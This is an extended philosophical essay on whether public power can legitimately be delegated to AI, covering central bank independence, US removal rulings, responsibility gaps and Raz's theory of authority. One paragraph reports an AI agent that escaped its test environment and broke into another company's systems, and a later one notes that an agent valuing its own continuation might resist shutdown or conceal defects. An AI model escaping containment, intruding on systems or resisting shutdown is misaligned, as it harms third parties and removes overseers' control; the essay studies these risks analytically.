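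Tucker can reply that causing a distribution differs from choosing it. Every interest rate helps either savers or borrowers, and a parliament that dislikes the result can change taxes and benefits. This reply works if only one policy would meet the inflation target. But if two policies would meet it equally well and one does more for people who own shares, the central bank has to choose between groups, and the target gives it no basis for choosing. Van 't Klooster and Clément Fontan make a similar point about company bonds. A central bank that buys them in proportion to the existing market still decides which firms get cheaper credit, even if it calls itself neutral. These objections suggest that a legislature should either make such choices itself or say in advance how the bank should make them, but they do not show that insulated central banks are illegitimate.

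### Two American rulings

On 29 June 2026 the United States Supreme Court decided two cases about protection from dismissal. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A statute allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court had unanimously upheld it in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine justices overruled that decision and held that the president must be able to dismiss at will the officers who help him exercise executive power.

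Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on Federalist No. 70, Alexander Hamilton's 1788 essay defending the proposed constitution. Most American states then had governors who could act only with the consent of a council. Hamilton argued that sharing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each person can accuse the others and the public cannot tell whom to punish. He thought the public could more easily discover the misconduct of a single executive, who would also have more reason to fear public opinion. Roberts concluded that the president must control the officers below him, so that people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when government goes wrong.

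Roberts's argument requires only that the president answer for his officials, as a minister answers for her clerks. He need not deserve blame for each decision they make about a merger. An AI system could easily fit into this arrangement, as long as the president could switch it off. It would fit better than Slaughter did because it could not challenge its removal in court.

Elections are also an imprecise way to supervise a trade commission. A voter who dislikes its merger policy has one vote to judge that policy along with taxes, wars and everything else the president did. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose dissent Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, wrote that accountability to the president is not "an unalloyed good". Government also needs stability and impartiality, and officials who can lose their jobs at any moment may become the president's tools. She added that the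 commission was already accountable in other ways. The president chose its chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss members who neglected their duties, and its priorities had visibly changed from one president to the next.

Roberts replied that insulating an agency from the president does not insulate it from politics, because Congress gains influence over it instead. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its effect. Congress gave these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes when the law still protected their members from dismissal, and the president now controls those powers too. Gorsuch thinks electoral accountability is good but cannot be the only safeguard.

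The other case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, whom Trump tried to dismiss in August 2025 over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. By law, a president can remove a governor only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. They also held that courts can review the president's reasons and that the Constitution allows Congress to protect the governors. They did not decide whether Trump may eventually dismiss Cook.

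Roberts also wrote this opinion and again cited Hamilton, this time in favour of insulation. Hamilton had wanted private directors to run the first national bank because he thought even a suspicion of political control would ruin its credit. Roberts also described how Congress, after printing too much money during the Revolutionary War, realised that it had to limit its own power. Kydland and Prescott wrote about this problem of credible commitment about two centuries later.

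The four dissenters had different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the president should be able to dismiss members of the Federal Reserve's board too, because the board makes binding rules and imposes penalties, whereas the early national banks had no executive power. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected that the Court had said too much too early. He thought a "brief order last fall" would have been enough (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the board's constitutional status lay outside the case and saw "serious tension" with the ruling on Slaughter.

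Several commentators share Thomas's doubts about the history. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that the early banks were profit-seeking corporations with no responsibility for monetary policy, and Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* calls Roberts's account superficial. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the exception may be hard to maintain because monetary policy is difficult to separate from other economic regulation. Roberts kept the exception narrow, writing that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

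Both rulings are about where the American constitution places executive power, so they do not show that Britain's regulators are illegitimate, or that the Federal Trade Commission was illegitimate from 1935 to 2026. The history of two early banks may make it lawful to protect Cook, but it cannot explain why unelected officials may decide what people pay on their mortgages but not which companies may merge. Tucker's criteria suggest a moral reason. Nearly everyone wants stable prices and can see whether they have them, whereas the commission must decide which business practices are "unfair", a word that people with different values understand differently. Sotomayor's point about impartiality still counts against giving the president control of individual cases. A legislature could meet both concerns by defining unfairness more precisely and protecting the officials who apply the definition.

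### Administrative law as a model for AI

Legislatures and courts have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests that the rules legislatures and courts developed could also govern delegation to AI systems. The proposal, which he calls preliminary, concerns decisions about AI itself, such as how dangerous a model must seem before its developer has to test it thoroughly. Because the rules come from ordinary government, it is reasonable to ask how they would work for other public decisions.

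American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions. John Locke was stricter, denying that a legislature could transfer its power to make laws at all. Congress must also be especially clear if it wants an agency to decide a question of major importance. Caputo would similarly have people give an AI system a limited purpose. People would either make decisions such as those about the military use of autonomous AI themselves, or closely instruct and oversee the system when it helps to make them. He would also require the system to follow set procedures, give reasons and respond to public comments, as agencies do when they make rules.

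The intelligible principle is the weakest part of the model, because judges have accepted very vague ones. Congress told one agency to license broadcasters according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity", and Tucker complains that the courts have turned the requirement into terms of art that citizens cannot understand. Officials interpret such phrases with some sense of what the legislature meant and what the public would tolerate. An AI system would have to rely on what it learned in training, which its developers may not fully know. Tucker's demand for a goal that the public can monitor would be a safer rule for AI than the standard American courts apply to human officials.

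Reviewing how a decision was made is a more promising safeguard. Judges can check whether a regulator considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even if they could not design a safe chemical plant themselves. Caputo thinks that tools for examining the inside of AI systems might eventually allow closer checks than are possible with human officials. A court that finds a fault usually cancels the decision or sends it back, and it can do so without finding anyone to blame. However, officials who dislike having their decisions overturned take more care with the next one, while an AI system improves only if the people who run it have a reason to correct it.

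Public comment may protect people less than Caputo hopes. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. An AI system could read every comment, as no human official could, but other AI systems can now write millions of plausible ones. The system reading them would therefore have to judge the arguments without counting how many people seemed to make them.

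Caputo also cites *Humphrey's Executor* as an example of how independent agencies can be, but the Supreme Court has since overruled it. The rules on reasons and comments do not depend on that case. However, he borrows from a body of law that assumes a legislature may delegate power and regulates how agencies use it. That law can help in deciding how to supervise an AI system, but not whether to give the system the power in the first place.

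### An AI system that sets interest rates

Milton Friedman used to suggest replacing the Federal Reserve with a computer that would increase the money supply at a steady rate. Suppose a parliament goes further and lets an AI system set the central bank's interest rate every six weeks, with a target of 2% inflation and no human vote.

The goal seems settled, but the target does not tell the system how many jobs to sacrifice to bring inflation down quickly. A formula that the economist John Taylor published in 1993 shows how much this matters:

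interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain, and it is negative in a slump. If inflation is 5% and output is 2% too low, the formula gives a rate of 7.5%. If the last weight is raised from 0.5 to 1 to put more emphasis on jobs, the rate is 6.5%. For the homeowner with the €200,000 loan, the difference could be €2,000 a year. Human committees rarely state such weights. A parliament that delegated to an AI system could be required to choose them openly, which would be an improvement. If it left them to the engineers, the engineers would be making a major choice about values and distribution.

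Public preferences about inflation would be as stable as they are now, so Tucker's second condition raises no new difficulty, but commitment does. The system has no election to win and no friends in government, but its promise is credible only to the extent that its settings are protected. A finance minister who could quietly raise the weight on jobs before an election would face the same temptation as in Barro and Gordon's model, and wage bargainers would know it. A human governor can resign in protest or go to court, as Cook did. The system could do neither, so somebody would have to guard it against the minister, and that person would need much the same protection from dismissal as a governor has today. Tucker also relies on officials' concern for their reputations. The system has no such concern, so the people who guard it would have to stake their own reputations on its results.

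Economists know roughly how interest rates affect inflation, but this does not show that a particular AI system would set rates well. The system would learn from a period when people set rates, and businesses and traders would behave differently once they knew a machine was setting them. Friedman's proposal to increase the money supply at a steady rate had a similar weakness, because the link between money and prices became unreliable when central banks tried to use it in the 1980s. Running the system beside a human committee for several years would reveal some of its mistakes, but not how markets would respond once its decisions took effect.

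The system should also have no power to buy assets. If it could either lower the interest rate or buy company bonds, it might buy bonds as the more efficient way to reach its target, and so decide which firms got cheap credit without anyone having asked it to. Restricting it to setting a single interest rate would prevent this, although savers and borrowers would still gain or lose from every decision.

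A well-designed system might satisfy most of Tucker's conditions, but only with a detailed mandate from parliament and protected officials to look after it. If its main advantage is that it forecasts better than people do, his point about expertise applies, and it can provide published advice while a committee makes the decision. The committee might come to approve whatever the system recommended, like the aid officer with four minutes for each file. To discourage this, the central bank could require each member to publish a forecast and a preferred rate before seeing the system's recommendation. Parliament could then ask any member who changed her mind to explain why.

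## Whether delegation to AI leaves no one to blame

The argument against letting an AI system decide aid applications also depends on the claim that nobody deserves blame when such a system wrongly refuses someone. If that claim is false, the argument fails even if power is legitimate only when someone can be blamed for its use. Philosophers have debated the claim since 2004, mostly using weapons and cars as examples, and several now think AI affects blame less than it first seemed to.

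### How the idea of a responsibility gap arose

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). If a machine works as its manual describes, people usually hold the user responsible for what it does, because the manual tells her what to expect and so gives her control. If it does something else, they hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias thought this arrangement fails when machines learn. He imagined an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that society would have to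 face cases in which nobody was responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they could not foresee what it would learn. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target, and Sparrow thinks blaming him becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.

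He compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape his commander's control but too immature to answer for what he does. The comparison can also count against him. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) points out that most people would blame an officer who gave a child a weapon if the child then killed civilians. In its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court found Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, guilty of recruiting children and using them to fight. Convicting him of this did not require the court to decide whether he controlled what each child did.

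The aid-application case uses Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which counts something as a responsibility gap only if a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, objects that whether the human would have been responsible depends on which human being one imagines. Suppose a bank mistakenly lists a refund as wages, and the system refuses the applicant because of it. An official who saw the same bank statement would have refused her too, without deserving blame, so this is bad luck rather than a gap. Now suppose an applicant's brother, Grant, repays €300 he owed her. The system finds "Grant" on her bank statement, counts the money as a public grant and refuses her. Almost any official would have known better or asked, so this looks like a gap, as long as nobody who built or chose the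 system was at fault.

### Four gaps, and the one that matters most for legitimacy

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people use the term for several different problems. In the aid office, these would be:

- *A culpability gap.* Nobody deserves blame for refusing Grant's sister.
- *A moral accountability gap.* The people involved cannot explain their own part in the refusal to one another or to her, because they do not understand what the system did.
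- *A public accountability gap.* The ministry cannot explain the refusal to a public forum, such as a court or parliament.
- *An active responsibility gap.* The people who design or use the system do not see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

The public accountability gap affects legitimacy most directly, because it is a failure of the relation Bovens describes. The culpability gap matters only if accountability requires someone to blame, but a department may have to answer in court for a mistake that was nobody's fault, as in the earlier case of the ambiguous aid law. Conversely, a minister who knowingly bought a bad system and uses the supplier's trade secrets to avoid answering parliament's questions deserves blame but is not accountable.

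The other two gaps matter less directly. If officials cannot explain themselves to Grant's sister, she may not get the recognition she is owed. If engineers think that checking the effects on poor applicants is somebody else's job, more applicants will be wrongly refused, which counts against the system on an outcome-based account.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace much of the public accountability gap to how governments organise their work. When software replaces officials who used to meet applicants, the power to interpret the rules moves to programmers and data analysts. Many of them work for private companies, and parliaments rarely examine their work. Data also pass between several agencies, so someone harmed by a wrong entry may not know which agency to ask. This can happen even with software that doesn't use machine learning. A ministry could close much of this gap by refusing to buy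 any system that courts and auditors are not allowed to examine.

### Tracing responsibility back

Several philosophers doubt that AI leaves culpability gaps either. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that technology creates them, and treats responsibility as a practice that can adapt to new machines. According to Mainz and colleagues, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp hold that in the relevant cases either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless. The usual way to find indirect responsibility is to trace the harm back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink and then drive.

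Königs applies this to an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she should have done more to find out what could go wrong. A ministry that installed its aid system without testing it on self-employed people would be in the same position. Königs concludes that gaps can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who worry about gaps to say when that happens.

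*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026. During a test at OpenAI, an AI agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days, and no human directed each one. But OpenAI had told the agent to exploit software flaws, had made it less likely to refuse such tasks, and had relied on a barrier that failed. Although nobody could have identified the flaw in advance, a company that tests whether an agent can break into computers has good reason to expect that it might escape its test environment.

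Tracing is less conclusive when people take a known risk for good reasons. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds a driver responsible for injuring a cyclist during an epileptic seizure because she knew she had epilepsy and decided to drive. That seems right if her seizures were frequent. If she had gone years without one and her doctor had cleared her to drive, few people would blame her, although the cyclist could still reasonably ask why she was driving. A ministry may likewise know that two in every hundred of its AI system's refusals will be wrong, but not which ones. If its officials made just as many mistakes, it can give a good answer when asked why it uses the system. In such cases, tracing leads to someone who owes an explanation but not necessarily to someone who deserves blame.

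The refusal of Grant's sister is an even harder case. Suppose the ministry had tested its system on 100,000 old applications, and the system had not mistaken a name for a type of payment in any of them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would presumably call this blameless harm. The dispute is partly about words, since both sides can agree that the system harmed her and nobody deserves blame. Veluwenkamp has since argued, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that two more precise concepts should replace it.

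Whether anyone could have foreseen an error also depends on how one describes it. Everybody knew that the system might misread a bank statement, even though nobody expected it to mistake a payment from a brother named Grant for a public grant. A better test is whether the ministry took reasonable precautions against the broader kind of error, for instance by having an official check any refusal that depends on a single payment. Once Grant's sister has complained, the ministry knows about the problem and can no longer call it unforeseeable, so the next such refusal is careless. A ministry also cannot fairly claim ignorance if it gives people no way to complain.

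The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that blameless accidents with AI are acceptable on the same terms as those with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what counts as reasonable care with AI, which is the hard question. Engineers can judge this for bridges because they have centuries of experience with them. This reply is stronger for new weapons than for an aid system, because a ministry can compare the aid system's mistakes with those its officials used to make, and can test it on old cases before it decides new ones.

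The claim that delegating to AI leaves no one to blame is therefore false as a general rule. It is true only of errors that reasonable precautions would not have prevented, and some of those would have been nobody's fault even if people had made the decisions.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson argued that so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. He called this the "problem of many hands". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were shut, and the captain had no light to show they were open. The paper argues that this was not a responsibility gap,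 because several people were responsible and the difficulty was working out each one's share.

The distinction is sound, but it did not help the prosecutors. They charged the ferry company with manslaughter, and the case collapsed in 1990 because English law required them to prove the crime against at least one senior individual. Parliament responded to the problem of many hands in 2007 by changing the law so that a court can convict a company for the way its senior managers organised its work, without first convicting any of them.

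A group can do harm without anyone in it being at fault. Suppose applicants for aid must live in the country and have a low income, and a panel of three hears an appeal from a woman who meets both conditions.

| Panel member | Does she live here? | Is her income low enough? | Should she get aid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

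The panel refuses her by two votes to one, although most of its members think she meets each condition. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Suppose that Ben and Carla each made an understandable mistake about confusing evidence. Neither mistake alone would have cost her the money, and neither was careless. If having no one to blame were enough to make power illegitimate, appeal panels would be illegitimate too.

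AI may well make such gaps more common in many systems, because it adds data suppliers, model developers and contractors to the people already involved. But a single system that logs every decision can also replace hundreds of officials who kept poor notes, which would make it easier to find out what went wrong. Which effect is larger depends on how a ministry buys and runs its system.

### Whether a gap can be good

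Mainz and colleagues assume that responsibility gaps exist and argue that they are good in one respect. Being responsible for wrongdoing can bring punishment, blame and guilt. Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, they also think it makes a person's life go worse even if nothing else follows. They imagine that Anna and Dora both die in a fight in which one attacked and the other defended herself. Nothing can now happen to Anna as a result, but her parents would still hope that she was not the attacker. If the AI system and the officials make equally many mistakes, choosing the system spares some officials from becoming wrongdoers without making decisions about applicants less accurate.

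An obvious objection is that automation also stops officials from doing good. Mainz and colleagues reply that doing wrong may be worse for someone than doing right is good for her, and that even if the two count equally, officials may do wrong more often than right. In their example, officials are right only four times in ten. If a right decision is worth 10 to the official and a wrong one −10, the average decision is worth −2, so she would be better off not deciding. They acknowledge that these figures are unrealistic, but the result depends on them. For officials who are right 95% of the time, the same values give an average of +9. Automation would benefit those officials only if a wrong decision were more than 19 times as bad for them as a right one was good. Refusing someone out of racial prejudice may be that bad for an official, but it is hard to believe that misreading a bank statement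 is.

They also consider whether it is paternalistic to take away people's work for their own good. A doctor could rightly feel insulted if a hospital replaced her with a machine to save her from making mistakes. They reply that they have given only one reason to automate a decision, and other reasons may outweigh it.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some obligations conflict so badly that a person does something wrong whatever she chooses. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients, for example, may feel guilty for years about the one she did not save. Danaher thinks letting a machine decide could reduce the moral and psychological burden of such choices. But somebody still has to tell the machine what to prioritize, such as age or the chance of recovery. That person makes the tragic choice in advance, for patients she will never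 meet. This is probably easier to live with, partly because it is easier to forget that some patients went without treatment.

Both arguments concern what is good for the people who would otherwise decide. In 2010 a firing squad in Utah executed Ronnie Lee Gardner with five rifles, one of which held a blank, so each marksman could believe he might not have killed anyone. This may have been a kindness to the marksmen, but it did not affect whether Utah was entitled to kill Gardner. Similarly, an official's relief at not having to decide does not entitle the ministry to refuse someone, or give the person refused anyone to complain to.

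### Accountability without fault

Governments already have ways to deal with harm without finding fault. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, report that when a public service fails people, they expect it to correct the mistake, compensate them, sanction whoever was responsible and prevent a repetition. Of these remedies, only the sanction seems to require a person at fault. The arrangements below provide the four remedies to different degrees, and so serve different purposes of accountability.

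| Arrangement | Finding errors | Deterrence | Redress | Recognition | Preventing domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Some | Strong if victims claim | Yes | Little | Little |
| No-fault fund | Some, if it publishes claims | Weak | Yes, often faster | Little | None |
| An official who answers for the system | Yes, if she can order checks | Some | Only if she can reverse decisions | Yes | Yes, if a forum can remove her |

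Under strict liability, people must pay for harm their product or activity causes even if they were not careless. In APA Blog's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze recalls that Helen Nissenbaum proposed this for software developers in the 1990s. Suppose a company's system wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, each of whom loses €1,500, and the company could prevent half of these refusals for €400,000. If it has to compensate everyone, prevention saves it €750,000 in compensation, so it has reason to act even if no court would have called it careless. But if only one victim in ten makes a claim, prevention saves just €75,000, and leaving the errors alone is cheaper. Many people who are wrongly refused aid never find out that the refusal was wrong. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive covers AI systems, but only for injuries, damaged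 property and lost or corrupted data, so it would not help them either.

A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring them to sue whoever caused the harm. Matthias noted that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault. Besides New Zealand's scheme for accidental injuries, the United States has had a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A similar levy on automated decisions could compensate someone who lost her home because a system refused her aid. Under a flat levy, though, careless suppliers would pay no more than careful ones. Raising the levy for suppliers whose systems led to more claims would restore some deterrence.

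Neither arrangement gives the victim a person to talk to. In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver still owes the parents an answer, because he caused a kind of harm he had a duty to guard against. It would be callous to tell them it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him. By the same reasoning, the engineers, testers, regulators and users of an AI system may all owe answers for the harm it does. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. This is plausible, but an applicant could end up writing to ten people who each refer her to the others. The law could prevent this by naming one official who must answer.

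Is it fair to make an official answer for a system she did not control? Goetze compares the people who make and use such systems to parents, who apologise and put things right when their child breaks a window, even if they could not have prevented it. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest that someone could accept responsibility for an unpredictable machine in advance, in exchange for the prestige of high office. Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* whether people can take on responsibility just by declaring that they do. Sparrow would object that it is unjust to punish an officer for something he could not control.

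His objection is strong if the punishment is prison, but much weaker if the only consequence is losing a post. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. An official inquiry later concluded that it would not be justified in blaming the government for the invasion. Carrington lost his job over something he arguably did not deserve blame for, yet few people thought this was unjust. Nobody has a right to remain foreign secretary, and anyone who takes the post knows they can lose it this way.

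### Blaming the nearest person

Making a junior employee answer for the system would be quite different. She could become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, protecting the technology and the company behind it from blame as the front of a car protects the driver in a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. The operators thought it was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Many early accounts blamed the operators.

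More often, the operator shares the fault but takes nearly all the blame. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. But federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber could have known this when it gave one person the job.

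Sparrow saw that adding a human operator may not solve the problem. Fighting may become too fast for people to approve each shot, and a pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe may only seem to be deciding. The aid officer with four minutes per file is in a similar position. If she approves a wrongful refusal, disciplining her may satisfy the public, but it lets the manager who set the limit escape notice. Wrongful refusals will probably continue, so blaming her defeats two purposes of accountability: finding errors and deterring the people who could prevent them. An official should answer for a system only if she accepted that role, has the time and information to judge how well the system works, and can stop it.

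### Whether an AI system could itself be accountable

In 2021 the philosopher Christian List compared AI systems to companies and other organised groups, which people hold responsible even though a company has no feelings. He and Philip Pettit had earlier argued that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can judge the reasons for and against each option, and controls which one it takes. An AI system might one day meet the same conditions. List, as quoted by Mainz and colleagues, would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, "or at least their legal representatives", are fit to be held responsible. This requirement is much easier to meet through a representative, because a ministry could represent its own system.

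Companies respond to penalties because they have money to lose and managers who care about losing it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for damage they cause. A system with its own insured fund could compensate victims. But its maker could give it very little money and let it go bankrupt, which would leave victims worse off than if they could sue the maker.

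Cranefield and Oren ask what software agents would need in order to take part in accountability themselves. An agent would keep records of its decisions, explain them when another agent or a person asked, and change its procedures if the explanation was inadequate. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which it could be sanctioned. Asking agents for explanations could help a ministry find errors, especially if many systems pass data to one another. But the threat of sanction affects an agent only if its designers have given it a goal that the sanction would frustrate.

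DeBardeleben doubts that an AI agent should be made to care about staying in operation, because it might then resist being switched off or conceal its defects. He recommends that the process that proposes an action never be the only one to approve and audit it. Human officials also conceal mistakes to protect their jobs, and a ministry cannot easily remove that motive. It can leave the motive out of an AI system and still hold someone accountable, as long as the people who run the system have jobs to lose.

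## Whether good outcomes are enough

Suppose the ministry could show that its AI system makes fewer mistakes about aid than its officials did. Someone who judges power by its results would see this as nearly enough to make the delegation legitimate, even if nobody could be blamed for the remaining mistakes. Applicants want the money the law owes them, and the system would get it to more of them. Joseph Raz developed the most influential philosophical version of this idea.

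### Raz's test

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz proposed the normal justification thesis. On this view, a person is subject to someone's authority if she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting that person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by acting on those reasons directly. Taxpayers, for example, already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, but few could work out what their share is. A revenue office that calculates it reasonably well helps them do what they ought to do anyway.

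The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that this justifies authority only over people who would do better by obeying, and only on matters where they would. Raz thought that a government's rules on drug safety might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist, and he doubted that any state has all the authority it claims.

He also held that in some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. People should choose their own friends, for example, even if government psychologists would choose better ones. This condition counts strongly against letting an AI system choose people's spouses or careers, however good its choices. It counts little against letting one decide applications for aid, because applicants would not decide their own claims anyway.

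*The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out another of Raz's conditions, that an authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. An AI system that decides aid applications might learn that people who apply after midnight often have undeclared savings, and refuse them because of the hour. It might be right more often than officials, but the hour does not itself affect whether someone needs money. It is unclear whether the system would fail Raz's condition, since a defender could call the hour evidence of savings, but Raz clearly required more than a record of good decisions.

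Raz's test fits the official better than the applicant, since a refusal gives the applicant no order to obey. The official has reason to pay everyone who qualifies, and if she would do this more reliably by following the system than by reading the files herself, she should defer to it. This shows at most that the system has authority over her, not that the ministry is entitled to decide the applicant's claim.

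Two of Raz's critics doubt that better results can establish a right to rule. Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no standing to demand obedience. Thomas Christiano imagines George, an opponent of the Nazis, who agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he would run it worse than anyone else they could find. George slows production by taking the job and following orders, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him.

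Raz replied to Darwall that the power to impose duties differs from the right to rule, and that his test concerns only the power. This reply may save the test, but it makes it much less useful for deciding who is legitimate, since legitimacy is an entitlement. The philosopher Nathan Adams would also require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with its power. A ministry could meet both conditions, but it is hard to say what recognising that responsibility would involve for an AI system.

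### Judging whole institutions by their results

Raz's test applies to one subject at a time. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, describes a broader view, on which a society should have whatever system of government would produce the best consequences, as judged by impartial moral principles. He supports democracy, but only because he expects it to do best. (Guerrero's claim that assemblies chosen by lot would govern better than elected ones is partly an argument of this kind.)

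Arneson stresses that the choice is comparative. To justify an undemocratic government for Canada, one would need to show only that it would do a bit better than every alternative, even if its results were miserable. By the same reasoning, an AI system that decided claims for aid badly would still be legitimate if it decided them better than the officials, and it would lose its claim to legitimacy as soon as the officials did better.

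The political scientist Fritz Scharpf gives results a more modest role. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), he distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from responding to what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their common problems effectively. He thinks the two normally support each other within a nation state. Output legitimacy also depends on institutions that stop those in power from serving themselves or special interests. A ministry that cited its AI system's results after removing the courts and auditors who could check them would be relying on only part of what Scharpf means by output legitimacy.

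Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a mixed standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no world electorate controls. They normally expect these bodies to have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. The bodies should also meet three conditions:

- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
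- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. A rival threatens its legitimacy only if the rival would do significantly better and the change would not cost too much.
- *Integrity.* Its conduct must not differ flagrantly from its stated goals and procedures. In the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food, more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

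An institution can be legitimate without fully meeting all three conditions, especially if the alternatives are grim, but its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets. This approach avoids calling an appalling system legitimate merely because it is slightly better than its rivals, or a good one illegitimate because a rival does a tenth of a percentage point better, as a pure comparison would. The integrity condition would also count against a ministry that promised a human hearing for every appeal but secretly had software reject them, however accurate the software was.

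Buchanan and Keohane do not think accountability is enough for legitimacy, since an institution can be accountable to the wrong people, as the World Bank has been. They argue that people outside the institution must also be able to dispute whom it answers to and by what standards.

### "What makes you boss?"

The best-known objection to basing legitimacy on knowledge comes from the philosopher David Estlund. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to anyone who makes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from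 the patient's consent.

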